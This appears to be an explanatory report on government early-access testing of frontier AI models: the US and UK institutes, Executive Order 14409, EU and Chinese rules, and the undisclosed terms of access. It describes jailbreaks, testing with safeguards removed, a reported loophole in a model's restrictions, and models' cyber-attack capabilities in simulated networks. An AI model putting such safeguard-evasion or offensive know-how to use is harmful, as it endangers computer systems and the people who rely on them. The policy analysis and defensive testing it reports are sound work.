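# Government early access to frontier AI models for security testing: terms, oversight and accountability for missed flaws

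## What government early access to AI models is and how it began

Government early access is an arrangement in which the developer of a new artificial intelligence (AI) model lets public officials test it before everyone else can use it. It applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models. Officials mainly want to know whether a new model could help someone break into computer systems and whether its built-in protections will hold up. They also look at other dangers, such as help with chemical or biological weapons.

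The United Kingdom founded the first state body for such tests in November 2023, and the United States set up its own at about the same time. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and is a research organisation inside the government's science department. The American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems, took on a formal role in 2026.

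### One round of early access

A round of testing begins when a developer gives government testers access to a model that is ready, or nearly ready, for release. The testers set the model tasks, such as attacking a practice network, and try to get it to do things it should refuse. They report their findings to the company, which fixes what it can or chooses to and then releases the model. Testing may continue after release.

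CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations by 5 May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

After a government tests a model, the developer decides what to do with the results. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions.

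A developer may also release a model in stages, giving it to trusted partners, such as the operator of a power grid, before the public. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government gets access before those partners.

### What each party wants

A developer wants to release its model on time and keep its trade secrets, but it can also benefit from testers who know things it does not. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run tests on national security questions, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. Government testers want to keep the government from being surprised by a model's capabilities.

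Trusted partners such as banks want early access to models that can find weaknesses in their systems, so that they can find those weaknesses before criminals with similar models do.

The software maker is the company or volunteer project that writes and repairs a program. It may never use the new model, but it receives the reports of flaws. It needs those reports to be accurate and few enough to handle, and it needs time to act on them. Daniel Stenberg (2026), lead developer of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions, wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that an "avalanche" of reports had left the project's main maintainers strained and overloaded. Since 26 October 2026, the project has required anyone reporting a flaw of low or medium severity to do so in public, where more people can help. Over 90% of submissions in recent years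 fell below high severity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, reported a similar view from an industry veteran, who sees the real problem as fixing flaws rather than finding them.

Users, such as people who rely on a hospital's computers, have no say in these arrangements or in the choice of what to defend first. A developer with finite staff and money "will miss things", according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, and the harm will fall on those users.

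### What the testers measure

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. One common filter is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them.

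A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers often run it with the safeguards reduced or removed, since a refusal would hide whether the model had the skill. A safeguard test measures whether somebody can get past the protections, so they have to be on. A model with very dangerous capabilities may still be well guarded, while a fairly weak model may have no safeguards.

In one capability evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the testers began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

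The testers then put Mythos Preview into a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which they estimate would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

These results could overstate or understate Mythos Preview's ability. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. But the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process per attempt, and the testers expected it to get further with a higher limit. It also failed a second simulation, built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer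 part, so the failure provides little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. Such results can become outdated quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version of Mythos cleared every one of the institute's attack simulations.

### Vulnerabilities and exploits

A software vulnerability is an error in a program that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method, usually a piece of code, for using that error. Many errors are of no use to an attacker, and many vulnerabilities never have an exploit developed for them.

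*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many online services use to process video. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and records which part of the picture belongs to which slice in a table, where 65,535 means "no slice". Real videos use only a handful of slices, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536, so that one real slice is numbered 65,535. The program then treats a nonexistent neighbouring slice as real, writes outside the memory it should use, and crashes.

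The underlying error dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code. Every human reviewer and automated test missed it until Mythos Preview found it. Carlini and his colleagues at Anthropic still thought the vulnerability would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

The model found it by working as a scanner. A model in this role reads a program's code, guesses where an error might be, runs the program to check the guess and writes a report. Attackers can use the same skill, so officials want to test for it and software makers want to use it.

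### Two kinds of missed flaw

Testers examining a model may miss a flaw in its safeguards. Separately, a model used to scan software may miss a vulnerability in that software.

The first kind came to public attention in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, the publicly available counterpart of Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), another company apparently warned the US government of a loophole in the models' restrictions on identifying software vulnerabilities, and the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access.

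Curl is an example of the second. In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos scanned curl's code for Stenberg, who published the results in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The scan covered 178,000 lines and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. The scan reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities, which are errors in how a program handles the computer's memory.

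On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic, using the company's newer scanning tool, reported such an error. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, called it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. Curl could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, and a malicious server could fill that memory with its own instructions and have curl run them. Programmez!'s *curl 8.23.0* (2026) lists the affected versions as 8.12.0 to 8.22.0. The May scan took place shortly before version 8.21.0, so curl already contained the faulty code, in a part that the scan's report listed as covered.

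Exploiting the flaw that Mythos missed in curl would require an upload of roughly the right size to a hostile server and a particular arrangement of memory, which differs from one system to the next. Stenberg thought a crash far more likely than a takeover. Years of automated testing and at least three other AI tools had also missed the flaw. It is unclear whether the September tool succeeded because of a better model or a better way of directing one. The case does show that a clean scan, even by a very capable model, is poor grounds for calling a program free of serious flaws.

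The two kinds of flaw need different fixes. A developer can often fix a safeguard flaw for all its users at once, but a software vulnerability needs a fix from the software maker, which every user then has to install. The flaws can also make each other worse, because someone who gets past a model's safeguards can use it to search for vulnerabilities that earlier scans missed.

### From the first institutes to the Mythos alarm

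Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the close of an international summit on AI safety. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would test frontier models before and after release for risks from social bias to a loss of human control over AI. The American institute grew out of Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed three days before the British launch.

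The first American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, came on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they gave the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after public release, and the institute planned to work with its British partner to suggest improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) pointed out that the agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) later noted that they made no provision for telling the public about the tests.

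President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, but the institute remained. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He also told it to assess foreign AI systems and resist what the department saw as burdensome regulation abroad.

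Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name. MacKenzie's reading is more accurate for early access, because CAISI kept testing unreleased models, renegotiated the two 2024 agreements, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Carvao's reading fits CAISI's wider duties, which had moved towards national security and competition.

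Britain had made a similar change in February 2025, when it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. Ministers said the institute's work would not change, but they also announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that it would not focus on bias, which the 2023 plans had listed as something to test for.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model was also far better at building exploits than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. When given flaws already found in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic held the model back from general release and gave it to selected defenders through a programme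 called Project Glasswing (2026), while discussing its abilities with US officials. UK AISI also received early access. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that governments felt they needed independent verification.

Some of the alarm rested on the company's own account. In May, Stenberg called the hype "primarily marketing" after looking at one modest finding, though he allowed that the model might do better on other code. UK AISI's results supported the claim of a real improvement, at least against weakly defended systems. They are stronger evidence of the model's general ability because the institute had no product to sell and had tracked the cyber skills of successive models since 2023.

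According to the Brennan Center, the release of Mythos partly motivated Trump's order of 2 June 2026. CAISI had been the developers' main point of contact, but the order gave the director of the NSA the power to decide, after consulting other officials, which models cross a classified threshold of cyber capability and are therefore "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, kept only a consultative role in designing the process.

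## How governments obtain access before release

Most early access is voluntary. Neither US federal law nor British law requires a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so officials ask for it, and the largest companies have usually agreed. The European Union and China have compulsory powers, but the EU can use its power both before and after release, and China's assessment mainly covers what a chatbot tells the public rather than its ability to break into computers.

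### The CAISI agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation obtains models by signing an agreement with each developer. By May 2026 it had five agreements, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It has no power to demand a model or delay its release.

While CAISI tests a model, specialists from other agencies give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. NIST describes any changes the company then makes as "voluntary product improvements".

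A company could probably withhold a model from testing before release. The 2024 agreements had no legal force, and CAISI would have to wait until the public release to test a withheld model. A company can also choose not to take part. Meta and Nvidia were not among the five participating companies, though Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* lists both among the American companies developing frontier models.

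CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because it covers tests before and after release, and NIST gave no separate figure for unreleased models. Some of CAISI's best-known work needed no early access because it concerned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone can download.

CAISI published its findings on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026, but it is unclear whether it will keep publishing. After reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing, Senator Budd's office wrote to two White House officials on 26 June 2026, asking them to let it continue where possible (*CAISI Letter*, 2026).

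### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a second American route, centred on the NSA. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, 60 days to set it up.

Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests of a model's cyber capabilities, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how close its model came to the threshold.

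A developer has no say in whether its model gets the label. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." But the label alone imposes no duty. Because the NSA can benchmark only a model it can use, a developer that kept a new model entirely to itself could probably delay the label until release.

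A secret threshold makes it difficult for developers to plan. De Mooy argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that a developer should be able to predict, before training ends, whether its model will face review. She points to export controls, which for decades have included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

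The obvious public threshold for AI is the amount of computation used in training, which developers know in advance. An earlier US policy set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU uses 10²⁵. Computation is a rough guide to danger, as De Mooy acknowledges, because better algorithms and further training can make a model more capable without pushing it over the threshold. A test of hacking skill measures something closer to what worries the government, but a developer can't run it before the model exists.

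The steps in clause (b) are voluntary for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to requirements on confidentiality, security and use. The developer can also work with the government to select the trusted partners that will receive the model early.

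Developers used to choose which organisations got access, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme, Daybreak. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by July the administration was dictating who got access (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. De Mooy said in early August that roughly 100 organisations had access and that no criteria for choosing them had been published.

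Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a new model. To impose such a requirement, the president would need either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress, according to an analysis at Just Security, a law and policy site. A later section of the order, in the Federal Register text, states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not rely on the order itself to challenge a label in court.

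### Where the 30 days end

Under the order, the 30 days end at the developer's planned release to trusted partners, which comes before the public release. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) and the Congressional Research Service describe the period correctly. News reports often describe it as the last month before a model's public release, as Breaking Defense did on the day of the order and Forlini (2026) did in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

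The government can get access long before the public does. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 31 October and to the public on 30 November. The government's access could begin on 1 October, 30 days before the companies' and 60 days before the public's. If the partner stage lasted three months instead of one, the government would get access about four months before the public. The order does not limit the length of the partner stage.

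Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company could offer three days and still comply with the order. De Mooy notes that nobody has defined when the period starts, what would justify extending it or what happens when it ends.

Her example is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released on 26 June only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. The public release followed on 9 July. A 30-day limit on the government's earlier access would not have shortened this 13-day gap, because the gap fell in the partner stage.

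The confusion may come from an earlier draft. In May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the draft would have developers share their models with the government at least 90 days before public release. Trump rejected that version hours before a planned signing, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The final order replaced the 90-day minimum with a 30-day maximum, ending at the partners' release instead of the public release.

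David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying new models. That is plausible when the government runs its tests at the same time as a company's own final checks, but less so when the tests find a problem that takes weeks to fix.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that those present agreed to the arrangement.

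The administration did not plan to publish the AI framework and would give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner wrote about the remaining unknowns in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports some of the framework's contents, as described by people briefed on the meetings. By their account, a covered model is closed, meaning that the developer does not let others download it, has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and poses a national security risk, though the framework does not clearly define either of the last two terms. This sounds broader than the order's definition, which is based on cyber capability alone.

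Officials from several agencies take part in the review. The model stays in a high-security environment throughout, with detailed records of who uses it. Axios' sources also mentioned limits on employees' access, which Nolan took to mean the developer's own staff. If Nolan is right, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which many earlier proposals did not do.

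Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers then examine nearly the same product the public will use, but this leaves less time to fix a serious problem, particularly if the developer has already announced a release date.

Much of this may formalise what companies were already doing. Semafor reported before the meeting that the framework would probably mirror existing evaluations, and Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

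The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering adding these models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. For now, the exclusion covers the Chinese models that most concern the US government, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

Adding them might achieve little. A source told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China does not care about that. Some smaller developers of open models worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

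### What refusal could cost a US developer

The order contains no penalty for refusing. The Congressional Research Service warned that the system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. De Mooy thinks the government could compel them only by invoking something like the Defense Production Act, a law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence.

Several critics nevertheless regard the system as compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto licensing regime on 26 June, and the Center for American Progress agreed after the framework was complete. They cite the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's models in June and OpenAI's decision two weeks later to limit GPT-5.6. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limit "bad news" and said the company had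 planned an open launch.

OpenAI's conduct is better evidence of pressure than the export controls, because the company publicly gave up a launch it wanted. The export controls showed that the government could take a model off the market, but they apparently followed a warning about a safeguard flaw rather than a refusal to allow testing. A developer considering refusal would have to take both episodes into account, whatever the order says about licences.

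In October, Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, also told developers to report security incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). An incident report might alert officials to a dangerous unreleased model, but they would still need the developer's agreement to test it.

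### The NSA's wish for access to every model

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at a public event on 27 August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One noted that access could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or testing the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model, or make clear whether the new programme was fully running.

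The NSA wants to use these models as well as test them. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The New York Times reported in August that the NSA was already trying out a version of Mythos, using it to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

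A government that tests a company's model is also a likely customer for it. Testing how well a model attacks a network also helps show whether it would be a useful weapon. Only the terms of access can prevent the government from using its test copy in operations.

### Britain's access and the US request to go first

The UK AI Security Institute relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. It cannot demand a model, fine a company or delay a release. Companies had been cooperating. Anthropic gave the institute early access to Mythos Preview in the spring, and in July the institute was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

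In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

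Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying it was available only to a set of US organisations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access. Then, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the American request covered these models too.

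Once a model is public, British testers can use it like any other customer. But they have then lost the chance to report problems before release, and they still need the developer's help to get a version with weakened safeguards.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The story did not name any model that the institute had received since.

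The episode showed that British early access depends on Washington as well as on the companies. The August framework might have settled whether an allied government can be a trusted partner, but people outside the process could not tell whether any foreign government qualified. Two days after the reversal, Conner still listed sharing models with other governments as an open question. If allied governments can be trusted partners, the order's timetable would already give US agencies access before them.

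### The European Commission's power to evaluate

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, if the documents the developer has supplied are insufficient. It can also demand access to investigate systemic risks, which are dangers serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation.

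The Commission first consults a board of member state representatives and may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It then sends the developer a request that gives the legal basis, the reasons and a deadline. The developer must provide access through a programming interface or other technical means, which can include the source code. If it refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power took effect on 2 August 2026.

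Article 92 of the EU AI Act does not require a developer to wait for an evaluation before launching a model. The Act's duties apply to companies that place models on the EU market, so a developer could probably challenge a demand to test a model it had no plans to sell there.

The Commission should at least know that a powerful model is coming, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model's training will use more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act presumes that models above this threshold carry systemic risk. If an evaluation later finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

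### China's assessment before public launch

China requires companies to complete a security assessment and a filing before they offer the public any AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The requirement comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. The measures do not apply to companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

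The company first tests its own service against a national standard. The 2024 version called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and required acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample. The company then sends its results and supporting documents to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can try the service themselves before the application goes to the national office. A company that launches without completing the process risks an order to suspend the service.

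Of the five routes, only China's creates a legal barrier to public launch. But the standard focuses on a service's output, including political content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. A model could pass even if it were very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the ability American and British testers most want to measure.

### The five routes compared

| Route | Voluntary or compulsory | Time allowed | Power to stop a release | Results published |
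|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary | No public limit | None | Some, before the reported order to stop in June 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary access; the developer cannot refuse the "covered" label | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | None under the order; the government has separately used export controls | No; the benchmark is classified |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Depends on the developer | None | Some, including its tests of Mythos Preview |
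| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Compulsory | The Commission sets a deadline for giving access | No approval needed before launch; the Commission can later restrict or withdraw a model | No general duty to publish |
| China's assessment and filing | Compulsory for covered public services | Before public launch | Yes | Names of registered services, but not full test results |

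## What the terms of access say and leave out

The terms of access determine what government testers can examine, what else officials may do with a model and who must act on a flaw. Most of the wording is secret. Executive Order 14409 covers the terms in one clause, and NIST has described its agreements only in press releases. The British government has published short memoranda with developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic has published a list of its promises.

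### The American texts

NIST summarized its 2024 memoranda of understanding (MOUs) with OpenAI and Anthropic when it announced them, but the full texts do not appear to be public. A spokesperson said in May that the two partnerships "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It is unclear whether the newer agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are also MOUs.

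For covered frontier models, the details should be in the framework that the White House finished by 1 August. On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, then sued. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the records' value was "measured in weeks" because new models were already going through the review.

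On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the office refused despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

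The government withheld the framework under exemptions for classified material, material that another law keeps secret, and privileged internal discussions. The claim that it is classified is surprising, because in August a White House official suggested otherwise, telling Axios that the administration did not have to "broadcast" things just because they were unclassified. Parts of the framework may still be classified, since the threshold for covered models is classified.

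Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The government has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because a developer that knew them could tune a model to score just below the threshold. The security benefit of hiding a clause on who may publish results or who pays for a missed flaw is less clear.

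### The developers' joint comments

The National Cyber Director's office reportedly sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which returned joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *White House Moves Toward Voluntary AI Model Review Framework* (2026). The edits are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies requested or which requests the government accepted. The companies may have asked for shorter reviews, better protection of trade secrets or limits on liability.

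Officials had good reason to consult these companies, because a voluntary scheme works only if developers accept its terms. But the terms also affect smaller developers, software makers and users. A White House official said on 3 August that the administration was engaging with "many more" companies, though the framework was already complete by then.

### Anthropic's four commitments

The fullest public terms on the American side come from a developer. On 30 June 2026, the day the government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company made four commitments in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

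1. It will give "designated government partners" expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that come with them. The partners can test both before broad release.
2. It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials and share the new safeguards it builds in response. It will also show officials its threat intelligence reports before publication and join the government's vulnerability clearinghouse.
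3. It will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.
4. It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation, and contribute tests and tools to it.

The commitments contain no deadlines or amounts, and Anthropic appears to decide which models advance the frontier enough to qualify. They came after 18 days of export controls, so the company had a strong reason to offer something. Anthropic described them as a mix of existing work and new proposals. In the same post, it called for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

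### What testers receive

Testers can use a model through an interface, which sends their requests to the developer's computers. They can also receive its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run a copy themselves. With an interface, the developer can log every request and cut off access. With the weights, testers can work without the developer watching, and they can keep the copy after the test unless the terms require them to delete it.

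No public document shows which form CAISI or the NSA receives. NIST says its agreements support testing in classified environments. This may mean a copy on government machines, but a developer could also run the model for the testers on its own secure systems. NIST also has not explained who decides when a developer should reduce or remove a model's safeguards for a test.

Britain's memoranda with Google DeepMind and Anthropic are no more specific. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company promises the UK AI Security Institute "priority technical access to its frontier models", but the document does not define the phrase or mention access before release. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) promises only continued research collaboration on capabilities and security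 risks. Britain had no published promise of access to rely on when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute in September 2026.

Developers have sometimes given more access than these texts require. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes voluntary work in 2025 in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British institute and CAISI "deep system access" to test their safeguards.

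The length of access is public only for covered models, which testers can have for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. The 36 months in the Google DeepMind memorandum is the length of the partnership, not the time allowed for each model. It is also unknown whether testers get extra time after a fix. If a developer replaced a classifier on day 25 of a 30-day test, the testers might have only five days to attack the new version.

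Anthropic has promised to have technical staff work with government evaluators during tests. These staff can help testers set up an unfamiliar model, though they may also see which attacks the testers try. The amount of computing power available affects the results more directly. Mythos Preview, for example, was still making progress in the British institute's simulated network when it reached its processing limit. A developer that pays for the computing therefore has some influence over how thoroughly testers can test its model. What other developers supply is not public.

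### Secrecy, ownership and insiders

Executive Order 14409 makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property protection, use and nondisclosure, but does not define them. According to Axios, the framework was supposed to do so.

Confidentiality rules would presumably stop officials from revealing a developer's trade secrets. They might also stop a developer from revealing how the government tests for dangerous skills. A developer under such a rule could know that its model had failed a test but be unable to explain the failure to its customers.

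The intellectual property terms should establish who owns what testers create, such as a jailbreak or a new set of test tasks. If the developer owned a jailbreak that government testers found in its model, the testers might need the developer's permission to try it on a competitor's model. Neither the Google DeepMind memorandum nor the Anthropic one has a clause on this.

The order's insider-risk requirement is ambiguous. Because it is a condition of government access, it most naturally covers officials and contractors who could steal or misuse a model. But Nolan took the framework to limit access by the developer's own staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives that reading some support, because it tells agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to protect their AI technology and suggests that these could include help with vetting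 personnel.

### What happens to the findings

Specialists in other US agencies can receive CAISI's results, but NIST's description of the 2026 agreements does not mention the British institute, as its description of the 2024 agreements did. No public term gives trusted partners a right to see the results, although a bank or power company would find a list of known weaknesses useful before running the model.

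No public term determines who may publish test findings, and for unreleased models they often come from the developer. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders can't judge that assessment without knowing which attacks the researchers tried and how long they spent on them.

Neither the published American terms nor these two British memoranda oblige a developer to fix a flaw or postpone a release. The closest is Anthropic's post, in which the company says it will "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations" once it has confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. For anything less severe, including most of what a pre-release test would find, the company has promised to investigate and notify officials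 but decides for itself what to fix.

### Testing a model and using it

A government tests a model to learn about it, such as whether it can break into a network. It could also use the same copy for operational work, such as analysing intelligence or breaking into an enemy's network, particularly if the developer has removed the model's safeguards. The order's list of requirements includes one on "use", so the framework may bar officials from using a test copy this way, but outsiders cannot check without the framework's text.

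More is public about the contracts for using the models, because The Intercept sued for them. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, about deals that the Defense Department signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each deal was worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for military use, brief officials on how their models performed, and forecast the risks of future models.

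As buyers, officials can learn some of what they would learn as testers. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products creates a conflict of interest, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. An amended OpenAI contract from February 2026 has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out the whole section.

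Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind covers both testing and government use, since it mentions a possible "Gemini for Government" product. Under a clause meant to keep the two separate, taking part will neither help nor harm the company's bids for government contracts. No published American text on testing has a similar clause.

Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, requires national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that staff depend on for their missions. Companies also may not make material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The aim is to prevent suppliers from disrupting an operation while it is under way.

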